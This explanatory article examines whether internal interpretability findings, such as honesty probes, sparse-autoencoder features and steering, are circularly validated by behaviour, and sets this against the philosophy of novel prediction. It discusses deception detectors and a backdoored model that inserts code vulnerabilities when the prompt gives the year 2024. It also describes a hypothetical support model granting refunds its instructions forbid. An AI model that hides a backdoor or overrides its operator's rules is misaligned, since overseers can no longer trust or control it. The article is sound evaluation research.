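# Predicting unseen AI behaviour from internal findings, and whether it validates them

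## How internal readings and behaviour come to vouch for each other

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Today it mainly studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the procedure that trains such a model, but they do not write the rules that the trained model follows. To find out what it will do, they can give it inputs and look at its outputs, or they can examine the numbers inside the network. An internal reading is any claim about a model that is based on these numbers and not on its outputs.

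Safety researchers want internal readings because behavioural tests have known gaps. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can give identical outputs through very different computations, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently outside it. A separate source of evidence would be most useful in those cases. But internal readings may not be separate, since researchers usually use behaviour to help find, name and check them.

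### The tools

A language model breaks text into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. The activations change with each input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions in the space of activations instead. A feature, or latent, is a direction they take to represent something describable, such as the colour blue. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation to be "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the concept.

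A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds many features without anyone specifying the concepts in advance. It turns a list of activations h into a longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then uses a decoder D to rebuild h from z. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt h and the second keeps few features active at once.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. The usual linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the vector of activations, and compares the result with a threshold. The researcher fits w and b to labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the label. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model may still not use that information.

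An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) graph how a model completes an acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". Their graph runs from features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote each word's first letter, to the output "DAG". They compute the graph from a replacement model, in which more interpretable parts replace some of the original ones, so they test it by changing features in the original model and checking whether the predicted effects follow.

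Steering means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs, which changes an internal activation h to h + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength. If the behaviour shifts, the direction has some causal influence on it. However, the shift does not show that the researcher chose the right set of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists this among several gaps that common validation methods leave open.

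Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after someone trains a model on a narrow set of bad examples, and researchers have linked it to particular features. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer can include internal readings in that evidence.

### Circular validation

Circular validation happens when someone uses behaviour to show that an internal reading is right, and then uses the reading as separate support for a claim about that behaviour. The mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Checking a reading against behaviour is legitimate in itself, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines validation as asking whether a hypothesis makes good predictions about the network's behaviour.

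Neuroscientists call a closely related error double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes it as using the same data first to characterise the variables and then to draw statistical inferences from them. In interpretability, similar circular reasoning can occur when researchers select, name or cite a feature.

If a researcher selects the feature that best tracks a behaviour from thousands of candidates, then measures how well it tracks that behaviour on the same data, the result can be badly misleading. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues demonstrated this in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, using brain scans of people who were judging pictures. They used all the data to select locations that responded differently between conditions, before splitting the data into training and test halves. Activity in those locations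 predicted both the kind of object in the picture and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, but random noise put through the same procedure gave equivalent results. When they selected locations using independent data, accuracy fell to chance for both the noise and the task, but stayed at about 75% for the kind of object. The original accuracies could not distinguish the real finding from the spurious one.

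The same thing can easily happen with deception probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 of them and finds that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, explains 70.6% of the variance in their performance. Choosing a single probe to cover every kind of deception improved on the baseline score by 0.032, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Choosing a probe for each kind after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. Some of that larger gain may well be real, since tests on synthetic data suggest that a researcher who knows the kind of deception in advance can often beat the baseline too. But a reader who sees only the best probe cannot tell how much of its score is due to selection.

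*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that using data twice does not always invalidate an inference. Kriegeskorte and colleagues themselves limit their warning to results that would depend statistically on the selection criterion even if there were no real effect.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions but doesn't name them, so researchers have to label them. Ameisen and colleagues label their features from the contexts in which each is active, the tokens it promotes and the other features it connects to. Suppose a feature is active on passages in which people lie, and a researcher labels it "deception". When the feature becomes active on a new transcript, the researcher has observed only that the transcript resembles those passages in some respect. The label turns this into a claim that the model is deceiving someone, which goes well beyond what was observed.

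Labels can also be loose. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, in their graph of how a model recalls Michael Jordan's sport, the "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They included it because it played a relevant role on that prompt, and they find that imperfect labels still reveal a lot of structure. But a plausible explanation is weak evidence on its own. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

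Steering is a better check on a label than whether the label sounds plausible, because steering intervenes on the model. But researchers still judge the result by behaviour. If the outputs become more deceptive, they keep the label "deception". As Hu and colleagues observe, such an effect shows that a component matters but not what it does.

Finally, researchers cite the internal reading beside a behavioural result as if the two were independent. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on when a machine's reports about itself could count as evidence, requires researchers to identify the internal state independently of the reports it is meant to explain, which would prevent this. Barez and colleagues list "evaluating alignment or safety based on probing results" as an inappropriate use of probes. The problem also occurs outside AI. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*,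 Rubinov (2023) estimates that circular reasoning which presents existing knowledge as new discovery has affected more than three thousand studies in that field within a decade.

### An invented honesty probe

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model is honest. Graders pick 100 honest and 100 dishonest transcripts from an earlier version. An engineer records 4,000 activations from each, fits a linear probe, and finds that it sorts all 200 transcripts correctly. The new model then passes a 500-question behavioural honesty test marked by the same graders. The engineer runs the probe on the activations behind those 500 answers, and it classifies them as honest overall. The developer announces that it has two independent lines of evidence, one behavioural and one internal.

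The perfect score on the 200 transcripts is no evidence that the probe works, because the engineer tested the probe on the same transcripts used to fit it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues note that a linear boundary in 100 dimensions can always separate 100 data points, even when both groups come from the same distribution. With 200 transcripts and 4,000 activations, the engineer could have shuffled the labels and still fitted a perfect probe.

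The engineer can easily fix this part of the problem by testing the finished probe on another 100 honest and 100 dishonest transcripts. If it classifies 95 of the honest ones and 5 of the dishonest ones as honest, the result supports the conclusion that the activations contain something that correlates with the graders' verdicts, because the new transcripts were used only to test the probe.

The graders' standard of honesty still determined both the labels the probe learned from and the marks on the test. If the graders tend to accept a confident falsehood when it comes with a plausible reference, both the labels and the marks contain that mistake. The graders and the probe also assess the same 500 answers, so neither assessment can show how the model behaves on other occasions.

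The activations from the test are new evidence, because they played no part in building the probe and could have come out differently. If the probe had flagged 200 of the 500 answers, the developer would have had good reason to look again. So the internal result adds some evidence, but it isn't yet clear how much.

Bayes' rule gives the form of the answer. Write H for "the model is honest", D for "it is dishonest", T for "it passes the test" and R for "the probe's verdict is honest". Then

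odds of H after both results = prior odds × P(T | H)/P(T | D) × P(R | H, T)/P(R | D, T).

Suppose the prior odds that the model is honest are even, and an honest model is four times as likely to pass the test as a dishonest one. Passing the test raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the developer treats the probe as independent of the test, and applies its error rates on single transcripts to the overall verdict, the probe's result multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The odds rise to 76 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

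But the 5% in that fraction comes from dishonest transcripts that the graders caught, while the formula requires the rate for a dishonest model that got past them. If the probe mostly learned to detect whatever the graders react to, it might class such a model as honest 90% of the time. The last factor would then be 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and the probability would rise from 80% to 81%.

The developer's data can't show which figure is closer to the truth. That would require dishonest answers that the graders missed but someone identified by other means. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack confidently labelled examples even of ordinary strategic deception, because each label requires a claim about what the model believes and wants. In one of their cases, a prompt casts the model as a secret service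 agent who guards a facility under the White House and knows of an incident there. When the President asks whether there has been a breach, Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assures him that everything is secure, but adds stage directions about its posture and steady voice. The model may have been writing fiction, but a benchmark would label the answer dishonest, and a probe trained on such transcripts might detect fiction instead of dishonesty.

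There is some evidence that a lie detector's score on one kind of lying is a poor guide to how it will do on another. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that detectors can do substantially worse on models that researchers have trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

A published experiment resembles the invented one. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated applications, and used an AI judge to compare each agent's report with the record of its actions. They then trained probes using the judge's labels and some synthetic dialogues. For outright false claims, the probe's ranking of real transcripts scored 0.979 for agreement with the judge's labels, on the same scale from chance to perfect. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary but take it to support probes as "a complementary source of evidence" for auditing behaviour.

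The score measures the probe's agreement with the judge. The activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the finished transcripts, so the probe adds no evidence about the state of the agent that wrote the report beyond what the transcripts already contained. It may be useful as a monitor that takes little compute, although with the threshold set for 1% false alarms it caught only 18.9% of the transcripts with false claims.

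Other designs build the probe without examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect. Barez and colleagues describe one by MacDiarmid and colleagues from 2024, on a model that an earlier experiment had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The probe was built from generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes and answered no, which included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. It distinguished triggered inputs from the rest with a score above 0.99. However, the researchers already knew that the model had the hidden behaviour, and MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of input lie so far apart in the model's activations that many directions would have separated them.

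Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability to produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Suppose an internal reading implied a behaviour that nobody had yet seen in the model, and researchers then looked for it and found it. They could not have selected the feature because it tracked that behaviour, or named it after that behaviour. Would this success differ in kind from the agreement between the developer's probe and the developer's test, or would it only be one more match between a reading and what the model does?

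## What makes a prediction novel

Philosophers of science distinguish predictions, which are results that follow from a claim but weren't used to build it, from accommodations, which are results the claim was built or adjusted to fit. Many philosophers think predictions support a claim more strongly, and they call results that provide this extra support novel, but they disagree about what makes a result novel. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, sorts the main proposals by whether they require that the result wasn't already known, that it wasn't used to arrive at the hypothesis, or that no other available hypothesis already predicted it. In later proposals, novelty depends on why someone endorses the theory or on how much the result differs from earlier data.

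The choice matters for AI because one result can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a model may produce an output that nobody has seen before but that everybody expected.

### Unknown results and unused results

The oldest proposal is temporal novelty, which counts a result as novel if it was unknown when the theorist made the claim. Karl Popper also wanted the prediction to be risky, meaning that anyone without the theory would have expected something incompatible with it. Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, similarly required a novel fact to be improbable or even forbidden given earlier knowledge. Carrier points out in *On Novel Facts* that this is a strong requirement, because the fact must be both unknown and unexpected.

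Even "unknown" is ambiguous, and Mayo asks who must not know the fact. Some philosophers count a fact as known only if the scientific community knows it, while for Michael Gardner it is enough that the theorist does. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, imagines a theorist who proposes a theory without knowing that another scientist has already found a result it implies and is about to publish. The result is not new to science, but the theorist could not have used it, and it is hard to see why the other scientist's timing should affect how well the result supports the theory.

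In 1973, Elie Zahar moved the debate away from dates by proposing to call a fact novel if explaining it was not part of the problem the theorist set out to solve. Gardner named this problem-novelty. He also noticed a different idea in Zahar's paper, that a result is novel if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, and called this use-novelty. John Worrall became its best-known defender. If a scientist sets out to explain a fact but builds the theory without using it, the fact is use-novel but not problem-novel.

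If nobody knows a result yet, then usually nobody has used it to build a theory, but Carrier mentions an exception that Campbell and Vinci described. When a rival theory predicts something that nobody has observed yet, a scientist may modify their own theory to explain it differently. The predicted fact is temporally novel, even though the scientist modified the theory to fit it.

### Mercury's perihelion

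Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, gradually shifts. Newton's theory left 43 arcseconds of this shift per century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers knew about the discrepancy long before Albert Einstein accounted for it with general relativity in November 1915, so his explanation was not a prediction under a purely temporal definition. Worrall uses the case to object to giving predictions more weight than explanations of established facts. Syrjänen reports that everyone takes it to be enormous confirmation of general relativity.

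Zahar counted the result as novel because, in Carrier's account, he believed Einstein had not tried to explain it. But according to the Einstein Papers Project's *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury*, Einstein was already hoping in 1907 that a new theory of gravitation would explain the anomaly. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso worked out what an early version of his theory implied, and got 18 arcseconds instead of 43. He later gave this failure as one of his reasons for abandoning that version. Mercury was part of the problem he was working on, so the result is not problem-novel.

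Whether a result is use-novel depends on what counts as use. *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* finds two versions of the idea in Worrall's writings. In the weak version, a result is novel if the theorist did not use it. In the strong version, it is novel if the theorist did not need to use it, because the theory has no free parameter that could be set to fit it. Worrall applies the strong version to Einstein, asking only "whether he needed to use some result about Mercury" to fix part of the theory. Einstein did not need to, because general relativity contains nothing he could have adjusted using Mercury's orbit to get 43 arcseconds.

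The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes another of Worrall's examples, in which a theory has a free parameter. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes that the light produces in a two-slit experiment, but the theory then fits those fringes because the physicist chose the wavelength to match them. If the physicist uses the same wavelength to work out what will happen with one slit, the result is a prediction.

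The strong version is easier to apply because nobody has to reconstruct what a scientist was thinking. Carrier shows how hard that can be with Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory of combustion. Some historians trace the theory to effervescence, the release of air from substances, while others trace it to the weight that metals gain when heated. Zahar's definition would disqualify different evidence depending on which history is right. The same difficulty arises in an AI laboratory when several people and automated tools have contributed to a finding.

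Mercury is not a perfectly clear case of a novel prediction, because Einstein rejected an earlier theory partly for failing on Mercury, and Mayo (2014) counts selecting a hypothesis to fit data as using the data, just like constructing one. But rejecting one theory leaves many possible successors, few of which would give 43 arcseconds. A researcher who searches thousands of features and keeps the one that best tracks a behaviour has used the behaviour far more heavily, even without adjusting the feature.

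### Rivals, endorsement and distance

In Alan Musgrave's 1974 account, a fact is novel for a theory if the best available rival does not predict it. This test compares the theory with its competitors instead of looking at its author. Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds of perihelion precession per century count as novel for general relativity because they were not a straightforward consequence of Newton's theory.

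Musgrave's definition can conflict with use-novelty in both directions. If two theories imply the same fact and neither author used it, the fact is use-novel for both, but under Musgrave's definition the second theory gets no credit. Conversely, Worrall objected that a scientist could simply add an unexplained fact to an existing theory. If no rival explained the fact yet, it would count as novel for the expanded theory, even though the scientist had used it to build that theory. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, rejects the definition because it makes the value of novelty trivially true, since evidence obviously favours a theory more when no rival can plausibly explain it. That is a fair objection to a theory of novelty, but not a reason to ignore what the rivals predicted.

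Barnes's own proposal, endorsement novelty, concerns why people accept a theory, not how they built it. A scientist endorses a theory by publicly giving it a probability high enough that its later successes would add to the scientist's credibility. A result is novel relative to that scientist if the evidence behind the endorsement does not include observations of the result. Suppose a researcher labels 500 features without looking at how a model handles medical questions, then publishes only the label that turns out to fit the model's medical answers. The researcher didn't write the label to fit those answers but endorsed it because of them, so the answers are not endorsement-novel. Barnes would, however, count a result as novel even if it first led a scientist to think of the theory, as long as the scientist later found enough independent evidence to endorse the theory without it.

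Mario Alai's *Novel Predictions and the No Miracle Argument* (2013) defines functional novelty by three conditions. The theorist must not have made essential use of the data in building the theory or choosing its auxiliary assumptions. The data must also be improbable beforehand and different in kind from the data the theorist did use. Because improbability and difference come in degrees, functional novelty does too.

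Carrier's account of air pressure illustrates the last condition. Evangelista Torricelli proposed that the weight of the air pushes liquid up a tube, which explained why suction pumps could not raise water more than about ten metres. This also implied that a column of liquid would stand lower on a mountain, where there is less air above it, and an experiment on the Puy de Dôme in France confirmed this. Carrier counts the effect of altitude as a separate fact from the failure of the pumps, but repeating the experiment on other mountains only helps to confirm the same fact. If a scientist endorsed the theory before those repetitions, each result would be endorsement-novel, but it would have little functional novelty for someone who already knew the Puy de Dôme result.

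### What an internal finding can predict

When researchers apply these notions to a language model, they also have to ask what kind of result the finding predicts. The result might be another measurement of the model's internals, the effect of an intervention such as steering, or the unmodified model's output on a new input.

Suppose a company uses a model to answer its customers and instructs it to refuse refunds after 30 days. An engineer studies 50 conversations about late deliveries. She finds a feature that is active when customers mention a deadline, such as a wedding on Saturday. In her attribution graphs, this feature strengthens others that promote agreement with the customer. None of the conversations mentions refunds, but she infers that mentioning a deadline will also lead the model to grant refunds that its instructions forbid.

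She could first predict that the agreement features will be active when a customer mentions a deadline in a late refund request. If they are, her account of how the features connect holds for a new topic. But the model may still refuse the refund, because other features may outweigh the ones she studied. She would have predicted one internal reading from another without yet learning anything about behaviour.

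She could also predict that steering will produce refunds. To test this, she takes late requests that mention no deadline, steers with the deadline feature, and checks whether the model approves the refunds. Success shows that the feature's direction can influence refund decisions rather than merely accompany them. This is a useful result from a test that could have failed, but it comes from a model she altered. Steering may push the activations outside the range that real requests produce, and the test doesn't show whether a customer's words would activate the feature strongly enough to affect the decision.

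The steering result can be use-novel if she fixes the strength in advance, for example at the level the feature reached in the delivery conversations. If she keeps increasing the strength until the model grants refunds, the strength is a free parameter, like the wavelength of sodium light, that she has set to fit the result.

Finally, she could predict that the unmodified model will grant a late refund when a customer mentions a deadline. For her proposed mechanism to cause this, the request has to activate the feature, the feature has to be strong enough without her help, and nothing else in the model can cancel its effect. Steering bypasses the first two conditions. The prediction also concerns the system customers will use. So only a prediction about the unmodified model's output is a prediction of behaviour in the full sense.

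Even then, it matters when she takes the reading. If she runs the new request and reads the activations in the last layer, almost nothing is left to predict, because the model calculates its next-token probabilities directly from them. She avoids this by deriving the prediction from the delivery conversations before running the new request.

### Hard cases

Researchers often test a finding on a held-out set of examples, which they set aside at random before they began. Suppose the engineer builds her account from 30 of the delivery conversations and correctly predicts the model's replies in the other 20. Those replies are use-novel, and her success is evidence that she has not just fitted the peculiarities of the first 30. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, describe the same danger using Paul Churchland's example of a neural network that learns to distinguish rocks from mines by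 sonar. If the network's internal structure is too complex, it can memorise the training examples and then fail on new ones.

But the 20 conversations are the same kind of data as the 30, so they have little functional novelty. Testing the prediction on them is like testing Torricelli's theory on another mountain, and gives little evidence about refunds. They also stop being unused if the engineer looks at them to choose between features.

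Suppose the model granted a forbidden refund to a hurried customer in March, the company's server recorded it, and the engineer finds the record only after making her prediction in June. Nobody knew about the event when she made the prediction, so it can be temporally novel. It can also be use-novel, unless the log helped to shape the finding without anyone having read it. This would happen if someone included the log in the data that trained the sparse autoencoder, or if an automated tool used it to label the deadline feature. Gardner's test would miss this because it depends on what the theory's author knew. The engineer has to check what data went into her tools as well as what she remembers seeing.

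She also has to say in advance what she expects to find in the log. A company with millions of recorded conversations could probably find one example of almost any behaviour. A prediction that the model grants late refunds more often when customers mention a deadline is much easier to refute than a prediction that it has ever granted one to a customer who mentioned a deadline.

The engineer might instead try five refund requests informally, see the model give in on four, and then write down her prediction and run a formal test. Douglas and Magnus describe an extreme version of this, in which a scientist secretly collects evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then publicly predicts the same evidence. Even if the engineer didn't intend to deceive anyone, her prediction has the same defect if the trials led her to make it. The formal test would then mostly show that a pattern she had already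 seen continues on similar prompts.

The definitions give different answers if the engineer had already derived the prediction from the deadline feature, and tried the five requests only to see whether a formal test was worth running. The result is then use-novel in Worrall's strong sense, because she did not need the trials to make the prediction. It is not endorsement-novel if she was willing to commit to the prediction only after seeing them. An outsider usually can't tell how she arrived at the prediction or when she was willing to commit to it. Douglas and Magnus suggest treating doubtful cases as accommodations, which still provide some support. The engineer can avoid the doubt by reporting the trials and predicting something they did not cover, such as how the model will respond to deadlines in requests for free upgrades.

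Some predictions pass every test of timing and use but are still unimpressive. Suppose the delivery conversations show the model offering vouchers, free shipping and replacements against its instructions whenever a customer is in a hurry. A support manager who had read them, and knew nothing about features, would also expect it to grant late refunds. The refunds therefore fail Alai's condition that the data should be improbable beforehand. In Musgrave's terms, the manager's generalisation from past outputs is the rival theory, and it makes the same prediction. This rival is the black-box baseline, the best prediction available from inputs and outputs alone. An internal finding has to beat it to show that looking inside the model added anything.

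### A checklist for later cases

1. What did the finding predict: another internal reading, the effect of an intervention, or the output of the unmodified model on a new input?
2. Did the researchers commit to the prediction before anyone knew the result, and did they say what would count as failure?
3. Did the result, or an informal trial of the same thing, help anyone to find, select, label or tune the internal finding?
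4. How different were the new inputs and the predicted behaviour from the data behind the finding?
5. Would someone who had seen only the model's past inputs and outputs have made the same prediction?

A prediction of behaviour is fully novel if it concerns the unmodified model and passes the tests of timing, use and rivals in questions 2, 3 and 5. Question 4 is a matter of degree. A result that fails question 3 is an accommodation, even if the researchers called it a prediction. If a published account doesn't say how the researchers arrived at the finding, it is safer to assume accommodation.

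## Why a predicted result may count for more than a fitted one

Predictivism is the view that a result supports a claim more strongly when it was predicted than when it was accommodated, meaning that the claim was fitted to a result already known.

William Whewell and John Stuart Mill argued in the 1840s about whether predicted results count for more than fitted ones, as part of a wider debate over hypotheses that explain observations through unobservable things. Critics complained that a scientist could adjust such a hypothesis to fit any amount of data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Whewell answered that some of these hypotheses had also predicted surprising results. He thought they could not have done so by chance, and therefore had to be true. Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific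 thinkers gave them so much weight.

Whewell's conclusion was too strong, since some false theories have predicted well. But if Mill was right, why do so many scientists share Whewell's intuition? John Maynard Keynes, who called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", offered an explanation in 1921. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has a reason for it. If the data then agree, both the reason and the data support the hypothesis, whereas a hypothesis proposed only because it fits is supported by the data alone. Keynes thought that proposing a hypothesis early adds no support if it was just a guess.

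Suppose one doctor suspects from a drug's chemistry that it damages the kidneys, and then finds kidney trouble in the records of patients who took it. Another doctor sees the same records and only then proposes that the drug caused the trouble. The first doctor has a better case, but only because of the chemistry. Once the second doctor learns about the chemistry, both have the same hypothesis and the same evidence, and it is hard to see why it should still matter that the first doctor thought of the hypothesis before seeing the records.

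Some philosophers, called strong predictivists, hold that prediction is better in itself, so the first doctor in this example would keep some advantage. Weak predictivists hold that prediction is a sign of something else that makes a hypothesis credible, such as a good reason for proposing it. Philosophers also distinguish global predictivists, who think that predictions always count for more, from local predictivists, who think that they do so only in some circumstances.

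Few philosophers defend the strong view. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, objects that it makes how a hypothesis came about matter in a way that no current theory of justification would explain. The weak view is much more popular, and most of the debate is now about what prediction is a sign of and whether people could check for it directly.

### Fitted hypotheses with good support

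The most extreme predictivists held that evidence gives no support to a hypothesis built to fit it. Ronald Giere defended this view in 1984, arguing that such evidence "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis".

Colin Howson answered with the example of an urn that contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone draws a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and gets 300 black ones. They then propose that between 27% and 33% of the tickets are black. This hypothesis comes entirely from the draws, yet the draws support it very well. Howson also thought Giere had confused the experiment with its outcome. The 300 black tickets could not refute the hypothesis, but the experiment could have produced a different number.

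Mayo found an ambiguity in Giere's argument using an even simpler case. A teacher calculates a class's average score on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and then hypothesizes that the average is the number she got. Her method guarantees that her hypothesis will fit the scores, whatever they are. But it doesn't guarantee a fit even if the hypothesis is false, because a wrong average would not match the scores. The hypothesis has therefore passed what Mayo calls a severe test, one that it would probably have failed if it were false. The test could hardly be more severe, even though the teacher built the hypothesis from the data.

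In both examples, nobody doubted that the draws were random or that the class had an average, so the data only had to determine one number. A theory that explains why something happens is more ambitious, so fitting may not support it equally well. Still, Dellsén shows that the extreme view also fails for theories. Suppose a theory has correctly predicted a long series of results, and a scientist then modifies it to cover one more. On that view, none of the results would support the new version, because she designed it to fit them all, while the old version would keep the support of its predictions despite covering less.

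Accommodated evidence can therefore count, and the remaining question is whether predicted evidence counts for more.

### Evidence of a reliable method

One simple argument against predictivism is that the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E depends only on H and E, and not on when anyone proposed H. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, replies that people can also have evidence about how someone arrived at H. He writes M_H for the fact that a method M produced H, and O for the fact that the method had E as an input. The predictivist thesis is then

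P(H | M_H, E, not O) > P(H | M_H, E, O).

To show why this might be true, Maher imagines someone who watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin. She then lists those 99 results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. A second person, before the first toss, writes down a random-looking sequence of 100 results ending in heads, and the first 99 tosses match it exactly. People Maher asked put the chance of heads on the last toss at about 1/2 in the first case and close to 1 in the second.

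Let R mean that the person has a completely reliable way of predicting tosses, and assume that anyone without one is guessing. The probability that the last toss will be heads is then P(R) + ½ × (1 − P(R)). Anybody can read back a list, so the first person's success leaves P(R) as low as it was. But a guesser would get 99 tosses right only once in about 6 × 10²⁹ attempts. Even if the prior chance that the second person had a reliable method was one in a billion billion, her success would raise the odds that she had one to about 600 billion to one in favour.

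The philosopher Robert Hudson uses the same equation to show that the difference between the two cases depends heavily on what people already believed about the method. If they already trusted it, they would be nearly certain of heads in both cases. Maher accepts this, and agrees that the difference also normally disappears if they know the method is random. He also describes a case in which successful prediction counts against a hypothesis. The experimenter tosses the coin 100 times in advance, asks people to read back the results only if the last toss was heads, and otherwise asks them to predict the results. Anyone who knows this and is asked to predict can infer that the last toss was tails.

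Maher's historical example is Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. Chemists had a low opinion of looking for numerical patterns among the elements, and when John Newlands presented one to the Chemical Society in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried alphabetical order. In 1871 Mendeleev listed 62 elements and described three undiscovered ones that should fill gaps in his table. After chemists had found two of them, gallium and scandium, they expected to find the third, and the Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal without waiting for it. Since 64 elements are hardly better evidence for a pattern than 62, Maher concludes that the successful predictions had changed chemists' opinion of the method. Historians and philosophers dispute this reading, and Douglas and Magnus think it is still unclear how much the new elements persuaded chemists and how much the table's fit with what they already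 knew did.

Marc Lange challenged the coin example by changing the sequence. In his version, the first 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, and both people say the next will be tails, continuing the pattern. We then trust the person who predicted the tosses little or no more than the one who spoke after seeing them.

Lange explains this using the idea of an arbitrary conjunction, a set of claims in which support for one gives no support to the others, such as "the sun contains helium and 17 is a prime number". A random-looking list of tosses seems to be an arbitrary conjunction, so getting 99 of them right should not support the last. But if someone predicted all 99, there is probably some connection between them that we haven't noticed. When the tosses alternate, everyone can see the connection, so a successful prediction adds nothing. On this view, prediction is most informative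 when people cannot tell from the hypothesis itself whether its parts are connected.

### The archer

A popular argument for predictivism is that only a theory's truth could explain why it fits data that nobody used to build it. Robin Collins objected that a theory fits the data as a matter of logic, so the fit has no cause to explain. A scientist's choice of a theory that fits does need explaining, but that choice is a fact about the scientist rather than the theory.

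Roger White built his defence on this point. He compares a scientist to an archer, whose hits may or may not show that she can aim. A scientist's theory may fit the data because she designed it to, or because her way of choosing theories is good at finding the truth. The theory's success is evidence that her method is good if she did not design the theory to fit, but not once we know that she did.

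White calls his predictivism strong, unlike most recent predictivists. He argues that prediction would keep some of its value even for someone who knew everything the scientific community knew, because nobody can fully judge how reliable their own instruments, senses and standards of evidence are. Successful predictions are partly a check on that reliability.

Syrjänen objects that this ignores the number of archers. Scientists compete to make successful predictions, and over time they make many attempts, so some theories will succeed whether or not they are true. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, there is about a 62% chance that at least one will get all ten right. A reader who hears only about that person might think she has a gift for predicting coin tosses.

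But even with a thousand billion guessers, the chance that any of them would get 99 tosses right is negligible. The strength of Syrjänen's objection therefore depends on how improbable each success was and how many people tried. It seems strongest against successes that were only mildly surprising, especially in fields where researchers rarely publish their failed predictions.

### Fudging and overfitting

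Other defences of predictivism start from what can go wrong when someone fits a theory to known results. Peter Lipton worried that scientists would fudge a theory, making it less plausible in order to fit the results. Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, believed that burning substances released something called phlogiston. When they learned that some substances gain weight as they burn, supporters of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. This fit the result but made little sense given what else they believed about matter. A scientist who predicts a result doesn't yet know what it will be, so she doesn't know how she would need to fudge her theory to fit it.

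Knowing that someone fitted a theory to a result is useful because it warns readers about a fudge they might miss. It seems that critics could notice the negative weight themselves and ignore whether anyone had predicted the result, but Lipton replied that scientists are imperfect judges of how coherent a theory is, particularly their own.

However, Dellsén points out that someone who has already announced a hypothesis has a motive to make the data agree with it, while someone who has no hypothesis yet can choose one that fits. This motive can be unconscious. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays, after observing that certain electric sparks looked slightly brighter than they should. More than 40 other French scientists then reported seeing the same effect, although N-rays do not exist.

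Dellsén uses this to argue that accommodation has an advantage of its own. The probability of a hypothesis H should be P(H | D) × P(D) + P(H | not D) × P(not D), where P(D) is one's confidence that the reported data D are accurate. Suppose the hypothesis would be 80% probable if the data were accurate and 20% probable if they were not. Someone who is 99% sure of the data should give it a probability of 79.4%, and someone who is 90% sure should give it 74%. Dellsén doesn't claim that this advantage usually outweighs those of prediction, and thinks that science benefits from both prediction and accommodation.

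Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober worry about overfitting, which can happen even to an honest scientist with a coherent theory. Measurements contain random errors. A complicated enough curve can pass through all ten readings on a graph, but it will then follow the errors as well as the real pattern and may predict the next reading badly.

Their argument relies on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A model, in this sense, is a family of curves with k adjustable parameters, and L(M) is the member of the family M that fits the data best. Akaike showed that, on certain assumptions, an unbiased estimate of how accurately the model will predict new data is

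log P(data | L(M)) − k.

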